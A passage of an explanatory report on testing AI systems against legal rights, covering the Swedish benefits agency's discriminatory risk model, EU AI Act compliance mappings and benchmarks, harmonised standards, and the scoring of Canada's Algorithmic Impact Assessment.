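# Testing AI Systems Against Rights-Based Legal Duties

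## What does it mean to test an AI system against a legal right?

Testing an AI system against a legal right means comparing evidence about the system with what the law requires of the people who build or use it. The evidence may be measurements of the system's outputs, records of how an organisation runs it, or both. Most of the relevant law is older than the technology. Statutes on data protection, discrimination and fair procedure bind a bank, an employer or a public agency whether a clerk or a model assesses people, and courts have usually applied them one complaint at a time. A model applies the same scoring rule to everyone it processes, so an outsider with the right data can examine thousands of decisions together. Testing is still difficult because legislators defined almost none of these rights in numerical terms.

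### A Swedish benefits agency

Sweden pays a temporary allowance to parents who stay home from work with a sick child. For more than a decade, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model, a program that learns patterns from past cases, to give applicants a risk score. The agency automatically referred those with the highest scores to investigators.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet spent three years asking the agency for information about its models, but it refused. They eventually obtained a dataset from the agency's supervisory body, the ISF, which had used it for a critical report in 2018. It covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random, which shows how often each group makes mistakes when the model doesn't affect who is investigated.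 Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men. For people with a foreign background, meaning those born abroad or with two parents born abroad, the ratio was close to 2.5.

The data have limits. They are from 2017 and come in separate tables for each trait, so nobody can look at women with a foreign background as a group. The newsroom also had to estimate the make-up of about 978,000 applicants by scaling up the random draw.

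Three kinds of right are involved. The right to data protection applies because the agency ran personal data through a model. The right to non-discrimination applies because the model singled out some groups far more often than others. Due process applies because an investigation can leave a family without money it is entitled to. Due process here means the right to know the case against you, to receive reasons and to challenge the decision before someone who can change it. Amnesty International added the right to social security.

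### Rights, duties and the evidence they call for

For testing purposes, a right is a claim that the law gives one person against another party. That party is the duty-holder, and the duty is what it must do or not do. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) explains that each government agency in Sweden is responsible for equal treatment throughout its operations. When an agency uses an AI model, the duty falls on the agency rather than the model, so measuring the model produces evidence about whether the agency has kept its duty.

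Some duties concern results. The clearest example is the ban on indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, stresses that the effect of the practice counts, regardless of intention. The evidence therefore has to show who was selected, who was refused, and how the groups compare. This is also the law's weak point in practice, because the person affected must first show a disproportionate effect. Someone whose loan application is refused on a bank's website cannot see the decisions on other applications.

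Other duties concern process. They require an organisation to assess risks before it starts, keep records, tell people what it does with their data and give reasons. One example is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The evidence for meeting these duties is mostly documents, such as a dated assessment, a notice or a log. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case against the benefits agency with a letter in June 2025, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, which asked how the agency processed personal data and what part any AI system played in selecting claims. IMY is now reviewing the AI that the Swedish employment service uses to decide what help jobseekers get. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), it wants to know, among other things, whether jobseekers were told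 about this. Testing the model can't answer that question, so an inspector has to ask for the notice.

An organisation can meet its duties on process and breach its duties on outcomes, or the reverse. A thorough DPIA does not make outcomes lawful, and a model with perfectly even outcomes may still run on data that its owner had no legal basis to use. Internal records can matter a good deal when testing process. In its main article on the Swedish case, Lighthouse Reports (2024) described a redacted 2020 note in which the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

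### From right to verdict

A chain of seven links connects a right to a finding that someone has broken the law. The table shows each link for the non-discrimination side of the Swedish case, using the first step of a fairness procedure that the agency wrote after criticism from its supervisory body.

| Link | Meaning | In the Swedish case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The claim that the law protects | Not to suffer discrimination |
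| Duty | What the duty-holder owes | The agency must not put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage |
| Requirement | The duty restated for one system | Selection for checks must not fall more heavily on women without good reason |
| Measurable property | Something an observer can count | How many women and men the model selects |
| Metric | The formula | Women's share of those selected, against their share of a random sample |
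| Threshold | The value that separates pass from fail | Failure if the share doubles, halves or moves by more than 30 percentage points |
| Legal conclusion | A ruling on whether the duty-holder broke the law | Depends on whether the agency can justify the difference |

Someone has to make a choice at every link, and the early choices are legal ones, such as which groups count. Lighthouse found that the model also selected people without a university degree 3.31 times as often as graduates, and people with below-median incomes 2.97 times as often as people with above-median incomes. EU equality directives list sex and ethnic origin among their protected grounds, but not income or education. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has an open-ended list that includes "property, birth or other status". The two largest disparities in the data could therefore be irrelevant under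 the directives but arguable under Article 14.

Whether selection for a check harms anyone is also open to dispute. The agency says it does not, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. If a court agreed, the reasoning would fail at the requirement and the statistics would be irrelevant. The agency's argument looks weak because the process can end in the loss of a benefit. The agency also did not explain why it had written an equal-treatment procedure for something it considers harmless, saying only that doing so was "appropriate".

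The result also depends on the choice of metric, even when the figures come from the same investigations. Among people who had made no mistake, the model flagged those with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish background. Yet its precision, the proportion of flagged people who had made a mistake, was 1.20 times higher for the foreign-background group. The model treats people with a foreign background worse by the first measure, but people with a Swedish background have the stronger complaint by the second, because a larger proportion of the flags raised against them are wrong.

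The choice of threshold alone can determine whether a model passes. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample and women about 56%. If a model selects women at 1.5 times the rate of men, women's share of those selected rises to roughly 66%, an increase of ten percentage points, which is well within the agency's limit of 30. Men's share could fall to about 22% before it had halved, and there would then be about 3.5 women under investigation for every man. When Lighthouse applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only the university-educated group failed the first step, because its share had halved. Every group passed the second step, which compares a group's share of the people flagged with its share of the people correctly flagged and tolerates a gap of ten points. Under the agency's procedure, the model was fit to use, but the supervisory body had looked at the same data in 2018 and concluded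 that the model did not treat applicants equally.

Even a clear failure on the test would not have proved a breach of the law, because the law allows a difference in outcomes that has an objective and reasonable justification. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim and whether the means are proportionate to it. The Swedish agency could argue that its models meet these conditions, since it defends them as more accurate than random selection and as a proportionate way to stop wrong payments. The data protection authority, IMY, did not weigh that sort of argument under its own law, the GDPR. The agency replied in September 2025 that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier, and IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case without deciding whether the processing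 had been lawful. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, a spokesperson said the agency had withdrawn the model so that it could assess the model's compliance with a different law, the EU's AI Act.

### Controls, tests and construct validity

A control checks that a process, document or safeguard exists, while a test measures how a system behaves under stated conditions. An auditor who confirms that the Swedish agency has a written fairness procedure is performing a control. Lighthouse performed a test when it applied that procedure to the 2017 data. The agency has confirmed that it uses the procedure but will not publish the results or say how often it has applied it, so outsiders can perform only a control on any later version of the model.

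An evaluation is executable when its instructions are specific enough for another person to run it and get a comparable result. The first two steps of the Swedish procedure meet this standard, since journalists who had never seen the model's code could apply them. If a group fails both, the third step is for the values unit of the agency's legal department to review the results and decide whether the agency can deploy the model anyway. No outsider could reproduce that decision, but it is the only step where reviewers can consider whether there is a good reason for the difference, as a court would.

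Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the concept it is said to measure. The agency's estimate of fraud in the parental allowance shows how it can fail. Case workers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them, but did not look into whether the parents had meant to cheat. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications were fraudulent. When Lighthouse moved the cut-off to four days, the proportion dropped to just over 6%. Counting wrong days may be a sound way to measure error, but it provides little evidence of intent, which is what makes an error a fraud. The agency has used the resulting estimate to justify both its models and the secrecy around them.

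The same confusion could easily arise elsewhere. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags problems in food-aid cases. Blake (2026), in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, points out that the official error rate that states are trying to reduce includes underpayments as well as overpayments, most of them unintentional.

### The laws involved

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives rights to people whose data an organisation uses and places duties on the organisation. The organisation must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, for a purpose specified in advance, and use no more data than necessary. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. The EU equality directives prohibit direct and indirect discrimination. Protection against racial or ethnic discrimination extends beyond employment to social protection, education and the supply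 of goods and services, while protection on grounds of age, disability, religion or sexual orientation covers employment only.

The nearest US concept to indirect discrimination is disparate impact, which is best established in employment law under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order could not repeal the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal bodies to complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put a system into use.

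The EU AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these laws written for AI across the whole economy, and it divides duties between two parties. Under Article 3, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. For high-risk systems, the provider has most of the technical duties and must be able to demonstrate conformity to the authorities. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, and an agency that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer from the start. This division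 affects what each party can test, because the provider can examine a model before anyone uses it, but the deployer usually holds the data on the people it affects.

The Act classes a system as high-risk by one of two routes. The first route covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on eligibility for public benefits. It is debatable whether that last use includes a model that only picks claims for checking. The second route covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

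Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency with an older, unchanged model could therefore have until then to comply. In the meantime, anyone who wants to test that model against the law has to work mainly with data protection and equality law.

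The amendment's new Article 4a makes such testing easier. To find out whether a model disadvantages an ethnic group, a tester generally needs to know people's ethnicity, which is among the data the GDPR restricts most tightly. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends that permission to deployers and to other AI systems, provided that the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

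## How is a legal duty turned into a test?

A legal duty becomes testable when someone breaks it down into requirements small enough to check. The Swedish benefits agency did this for one duty when it wrote its fairness procedure. The provider of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act has many duties to break down, and the Act's wording is of limited help. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" without specifying what level is appropriate. Research groups have proposed several ways to fill in the detail. The European standards bodies are writing the official version but are behind schedule.

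### Eleven requirements and 66 methods

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) maps the duties on high-risk systems to specific checks. It first groups the Act's scattered obligations under eleven headings. Seven are principles for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight, privacy and fairness, that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. These principles aren't legally binding, so the paper uses them only to sort the Act's binding obligations. The other four headings are areas that the principles cover only in part: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

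The team then split the headings into 48 sub-requirements. Privacy and data governance, for example, became data minimisation, privacy-enhancing measures, access and security, data provenance and consent management. Some sub-requirements come directly from the Act. The team had to infer the others to have something to check, and it accepts that other people could reasonably divide the duties differently.

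For each sub-requirement, the team looked for an authoritative source on existing practice in organisations. It drew on the GDPR, international technical standards and a manual for AI auditors from the professional association ISACA, and turned to the scientific literature where these were too vague. For data minimisation, the source is Article 5 of the GDPR, and one resulting method is to verify that an organisation collects only the data it strictly needs for a defined purpose.

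Finally, the team labelled each method as a control or a test and recorded its target, which can be the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. The data minimisation method is a control on data and processes. The following totals show the number of entries under each heading.

| Requirement | Sub-requirements | Methods | Of which tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 3 | 7 | 0 |
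| Technical robustness and safety | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Transparency | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Accountability | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 4 | 0 |
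| **Total** | **48** | **66** | **13** |

Four-fifths of the methods are controls. Forty-five methods target organisational processes, while only nine target the model. The only privacy test checks whether the organisation encrypts its data, which helps protect against theft but doesn't show whether the organisation should hold the data at all. There are no tests for accountability, so an assessor could confirm that people have a way to contest a decision without finding out whether a complaint has ever changed one.

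The labels account for part of this imbalance. Encryption is labelled a test and pseudonymisation a control, although an inspector would check both in much the same way. Manual override is also labelled a control, but an assessor could test it by trying to take over a running system and timing how long that takes. The zero for human oversight partly results from how the team sorted its methods, and doesn't prove that oversight can't be measured.

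The figure of 13 is also generous, because several of the tests only check whether somebody else has done testing. The method for fairness in algorithms is to verify that the organisation applies fairness metrics across protected groups. It doesn't specify a metric or a value that would count as failure, so two assessors could follow it faithfully and disagree about the same system. The Swedish agency's thresholds were far too lenient, but they were at least numbers that outsiders could apply. The fairness method comes from the auditors' manual, and none of the works that the mapping cites for methods under that heading is equality legislation, so an assessor gets no guidance on who the comparator should be or what might justify a difference.

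Buscemi and colleagues tested the mapping with the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania, on a system that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of connected vehicles. Under fairness, the entry for detecting bias records that engineers balanced the attack data so that detection would be representative, and the entry for participatory design records that security experts and engineers reviewed the detection rules. Neither entry concerns a protected group. That's understandable for software that inspects network traffic, but it leaves open how well the mapping would work for a recruitment tool or a benefits model.

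### From a duty to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it is much closer to an executable evaluation than an instruction to "verify" something is. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) presents the first suite of benchmarks derived from the Act. The suite covers large language models, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper starts from six principles in Recital 27, derives technical requirements for each, and matches these with existing benchmarks where it can. Every score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

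The privacy duty narrows at each step. Article 2(7) of the Act confirms that EU law on personal data applies to the data that providers and deployers process. This brings in the whole of the GDPR, including its rules on lawful grounds, purposes and people's access to their own data. But the suite examines a model without the organisation around it, so the team reduced the duty to whether the training set contains private data and whether anyone can extract it. The benchmark is a basic memorisation test. It gives the model context, such as a person's name, and checks whether the model responds with a matching detail, such as that person's email address. A proper test requires access to the model's training data, which the team didn't have for most models, so it used part of a public dataset called the Pile.

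All 12 models scored a perfect 1 for privacy. Guldimann and colleagues took this as a failure of the benchmark, which could not detect memorisation in any model. It checked for a few people's details, which may not have been in the models' training data, so a better search might still find memorisation.

The empty result still raised the overall scores, so a buyer who looked only at those would give the models credit for a test that didn't work. Each model's overall score is the average of its scores on the five principles that the suite covers, and every model got 0.99 or 1.00 on one of them, privacy and data governance. Without that principle, GPT-4 Turbo's average would fall from 0.84 to 0.80 and Llama 2-7B's from 0.72 to 0.65.

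Some of the lowest scores were for fairness. One benchmark measured how much a model's judgements about people's income depended on their sex. The other compared a model's recommendations to people with different protected characteristics. Combined scores ranged from 0.37 for Qwen1.5-72B to 0.63 for Llama 2-70B, while GPT-4 Turbo, the best model overall, scored 0.50. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't measure the systems that people use today.

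Such scores are still hard to interpret. A fairness score of 0.50 doesn't show whether a model is lawful, because no statute or court has set a pass mark for either benchmark. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot convert their scores into findings on compliance until there are standards for doing so. They did conclude that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about training and training data. They could have reached that conclusion with a control, by asking developers for the documents.

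For some requirements, the team found no usable test:

- **Human oversight.** The team decided that this principle concerns how people deploy a system and places no technical requirement on the underlying model.
- **Explainability.** There were no adequate tools for explaining the output of a large language model, or for measuring how good an explanation is. A model can produce a reason for its answer, but the reason isn't reliable evidence of how it got there.
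- **Corrigibility.** The team found no clear technical definition and no benchmark.

The last of these gaps may come from a misreading. The word comes from Article 7, where one factor in deciding whether a type of use is high-risk is whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". For someone who has lost a benefit, that depends on whether an appeal can restore the payments and how long it takes. Case files could provide evidence on this, but no benchmark of the model alone could. All three gaps matter for due process, so the suite is of very little use for testing that right.

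### What existing benchmarks cover

COMPL-AI began with the law and looked for benchmarks to match. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) instead took benchmarks that AI developers already use and compared what they cover with the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do) that developers of the most powerful models have to consider when they assess large-scale risks.

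The team chose five benchmarks mentioned in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether recent designs do better. Together they contain 194,955 questions, too many to sort by hand, so the team used a language model to label them. To choose the model, the team compared three models' labels with those human experts had given a sample of 597 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then labelled the full set, and could give a question more than one label.

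Coverage was very uneven. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions dealt with the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 17.2% dealt with discriminatory bias. No question dealt with evading human oversight, with self-replication or self-improvement, or with automated AI research.

The figures for bias matter most for non-discrimination law. About 56,000 questions concerned discriminatory bias, and 96.4% of them came from a single benchmark, BBQ, which uses ambiguous situations to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics from a largely Western point of view and leaves gaps where characteristics such as race and gender combine. Anything BBQ misses is therefore likely to be missing from most of the public evidence. Only two of the five developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported using it in the documents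 the team reviewed.

Privacy is not among the Code's 22 categories, so Prandi and colleagues have no result on data protection. Their zeros also apply only to these six benchmarks, which exclude any that focus on coding or mathematics. Developers commission other, more specialised tests, often confidentially.

Some results depended heavily on how the team grouped the categories. When it combined them into broader risks, harmful manipulation appeared to have 88.2% coverage, a total that includes all the questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 of the 171,846 questions in the group test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone, so the figure reflects how broadly the team defined the risk more than how much relevant testing there is.

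### Language models as assessors

The same study provides some evidence on whether language models can help to assess compliance. Gemini's overall agreement with the experts was high, and no human team could have labelled nearly 200,000 questions at a reasonable cost. However, Gemini labelled 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. It labelled the same number as testing hallucination, and 1,855 as testing unreliable performance. It seems unlikely that three-quarters of the exam's questions, which experts wrote to be difficult, probe harmful intentions. The near-identical totals suggest that the model applied the three labels together as a group.

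The expert sample included only 30 questions from that benchmark, so an error of this kind could have little effect on the average agreement. Anyone who uses a model as an assessor needs to check its accuracy separately for each type of material. Sorting an exam question into a category is also much easier than deciding whether a provider's risk management meets Article 9. That decision requires legal interpretation as well as facts about the organisation, and sorting questions well doesn't show that a model can make it.

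### Writing conflicts between rights in logic

The methods described so far deal with one duty at a time, but courts often have to decide between conflicting rights. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes expressing these decisions in defeasible logic, a form of reasoning in which a conclusion stands until new information overturns it. For example, police use of facial recognition might be lawful because it improves public safety and no less intrusive option exists, but evidence that the system is biased could overturn that conclusion.

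The assessor first lists the situations in which people will use a system, and the legal obligations and rights that each one involves. The assessor then records whether the use promotes or demotes each right, and ranks the rights for that situation. A set of rules then determines which right prevails.

One example compares three versions of an AI system that helps a university allocate scholarships. The first asks students for consent and stores as little data as possible, which promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. The second doesn't ask for consent, but it is transparent and selects students with low incomes, so it promotes the right to social assistance and demotes privacy. The third also doesn't ask for consent and selects on academic performance, so it promotes merit and demotes privacy. All three have the same purpose and could run on much the same software. This supports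 the team's objection to how the AI Act classifies systems by intended use, because the effect on rights depends on details that the purpose leaves out.

In another example, a developer trains a system on patients' clinical data without their consent to help fight a deadly pandemic. The ranking puts privacy first and public health second. Because the system demotes privacy, the rules move down the ranking and select public health.

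Ferrigno and colleagues also suggest a score. In a ranking of *y* rights, the right in position *x* has a weight of *y*/*x*. The score is the total weight of the rights that the rules choose, minus the total weight of the rights that the system demotes:

score = Σ(*y*/*x*) for chosen rights − Σ(*y*/*x*) for demoted rights

In the pandemic example, public health contributes 2/2 = 1 and privacy subtracts 2/1 = 2, which gives a score of −1. The developer minimises legal risk by keeping the set of uses with the highest total score. If a better-scoring use were available, the formula would give the developer a reason to drop the pandemic system, even though public health had prevailed over privacy under the rules.

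Writing the reasoning down like this lets a critic see exactly which ranking or assumption to attack. The scheme is much weaker as a test of proportionality. A use either demotes a right or it doesn't, so training on a hundred patients' records counts the same as training on ten million. The rule that moves down the ranking is also too permissive, because it applies whenever a system demotes the first right, with no check on whether the developer could have asked for consent. The team expects a lawyer to weigh the aim, the alternatives and the balance of benefits and harms before the rules apply. That weighing is most of the difficulty, and the logic only records its result. The team has left a complete formal model and working algorithms to future research.

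### Harmonised standards

None of these proposals has any legal force. The official route from duty to test is a harmonised standard, a technical document that the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies and then lists in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements, but only those the standard covers. The provider then doesn't have to justify its methods from scratch, and anyone who thinks they are inadequate has to make that case.

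The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, so they shortened the procedure. Under the change described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the formal vote if the public enquiry, the stage at which national members and others comment, has a positive outcome. The two bodies then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. A first edition could therefore give providers a presumption of conformity while known objections to it remain unanswered.

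Only one harmonised standard existed by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system under Article 17 of the Act, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues lists four methods for quality management, all of them controls. The first presumption of conformity therefore covers how a provider organises its work, but not how a model treats women or people with a foreign background.

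Providers that already follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management, can't use it as a substitute. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office found the standard not fully aligned with the Act. The 22 of the mapping's 66 methods that cite ISO/IEC 42001 may still be sensible checks, but following that standard brings no presumption of conformity.

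Other standards are still drafts. The public enquiry on the cybersecurity draft ran until 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the logging draft went to enquiry in May, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The risk management draft has taken longer. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters had finished it in December and sent it to the Commission. The German enquiry closed only on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October. It refers developers to the Code of Practice, but the European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard can provide the presumption.

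The draft that matters most for discrimination is prEN 18283, on managing bias. Work on it began in November 2024, and the German standards body published an English version of the draft in November 2026. The summary in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from data or from algorithm design choices. The scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording fits equality law poorly, because indirect discrimination depends on a practice's effect and justification, and a disadvantage can be unlawful even if the provider did not list it as unwanted. The finished standard may well cover other bias too, since the summary says "includes". If it doesn't, a provider could conform by controlling the biases it chose to specify and still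 face a successful discrimination claim.

*Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies, groups the limits of standardisation under feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. One practical obstacle is access to sensitive data such as ethnicity. Article 10(5) was the Act's original permission to process such data for bias detection. Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for the bias draft, listed it as "not being standardised currently" in the 2025 slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. Unless that has changed, testers who follow the new standard will still have to work out from the Act and the GDPR whether they may use the data they need.

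## How does Canada's scored questionnaire work?

Canadian federal departments have had a fixed procedure since 2020, while European providers are still waiting for most of their standards. The Canadian questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), assigns points to answers about an automated system and uses them to place the system at one of four impact levels. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study that also covered questionnaires from the US government and Microsoft, notes that only the Canadian one scores answers as the user enters them.

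The level determines which safeguards the department must provide under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, and its directives bind departments. The levels draw on the administrative law principle of procedural fairness, which the directive defines as requiring more or less depending on the significance of a decision and its effect on a person's rights and interests. The AIA uses a score to place a whole system on that scale before it makes any decisions, whereas a judge would assess a particular decision after hearing the case.

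### Which systems need an assessment

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to systems these institutions developed or bought after 1 April 2020 and older ones they have significantly modified. The software doesn't have to be AI. Rules that staff wrote from experience are in scope if they replace or assist judgement, but a program that only checks a statutory age limit is not. Pilots are also covered if they affect real clients.

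The directive would almost certainly cover a model like the Swedish benefits agency's. The guide lists opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, and it includes systems that give an officer a score. The agency could not avoid an assessment by arguing that a human investigator always decides. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can.

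### From answers to a level

The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page last updated in May 2026. The risk questions cover six areas:

- **Project:** why the department wants to automate, and whether the clients include disadvantaged groups.
- **System:** what the system can do and who developed it.
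- **Algorithm:** whether it can explain its outputs, and how it uses protected characteristics.
- **Decision:** the type of decision and the line of business.
- **Impact:** likely effects on rights, dignity, health and income, and how long they last.
- **Data:** whether the system uses personal information, and how sensitive it is.

The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Each answer is worth a set number of points. The table shows the maximum for each area, with scores for an invented system that recommends whether to grant or refuse a housing benefit.

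| Area | Questions | Maximum | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **94** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | 54 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **60** |

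The mitigation score affects the result only if it reaches 80% of its maximum. The tool then deducts 15% from the raw score:

current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80% of 77

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% of 77 or more

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

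The housing system has 60 mitigation points, or 77.9% of the maximum, so it gets no deduction. Its current score is 94, or 55.6% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. Two more mitigation points would bring it to 80.5% and qualify it for the deduction, lowering its current score to 79.9, or 47.3%, which is Level II. A single extra safeguard could therefore move the system down one level, which is the most the deduction can ever move it.

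Missing information can have the same effect. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer chooses the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means an unknown risk is scored as the lowest risk. If the housing team's uncertainty removed ten points from the raw score, the system would have 84 points, or 49.7%, and fall to Level II without any change to the software.

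The weights raise a problem of construct validity. The directive describes the levels mainly by a decision's effects, which at Level IV are often "irreversible and perpetual", but the impact and decision areas together provide at most 60 of the 169 points. A system with the worst possible answers in both areas would score 35.5% from them, and would need about 26 points from other areas to reach even Level III. Most systems with grave effects would probably get those points, since they tend to use personal data and serve vulnerable people. But a simple program that makes a devastating decision from a few fields of data could score too low for the severity of its effects.

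### What each level requires

The table below lists the main duties in the directive's 2023 text. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's method for studying how a measure affects groups that differ by gender, age, disability, race or other factors.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice on every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | Same as Level III |
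| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Gender-based Analysis Plus | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
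| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |
| Bias testing before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recourse | Tell clients how they can challenge the decision | Same | Same | Same |

If the housing system fell from Level III to Level II, the department could let it refuse claims without a human decision. The system would also no longer need the deputy head's approval.

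The Treasury Board amended the directive again in June 2025. The draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), extended notice to Level I and required a senior official's approval at the two lowest levels. It also added accuracy and infringements of human rights to what departments must test for, and required recourse to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". The adopted text differs from the draft in at least some of its numbering, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists testing for accuracy as well as bias among the duties at every level.

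The score decides which of these duties apply, but it doesn't measure whether the department meets them. A Level II result means that an expert must review the system, but it doesn't show what the review will find. A system at any level could be lawful or discriminatory. Even the mitigation questions cover controls, in the sense used earlier. A department earns points for having a process to test its data for bias, even if the test finds a serious disparity. The directive requires bias testing at every level but names no metric or threshold, so a department has to choose its own, as the Swedish agency did.

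### A published assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how one department answered the questions for a model used with Employment Insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. Officers recalculate a claim when new information arrives. The department reports that this produced about 300,000 pieces of work a year from 2013 and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. It trained the model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the cases in the last group and send officers those more likely to change the benefit.

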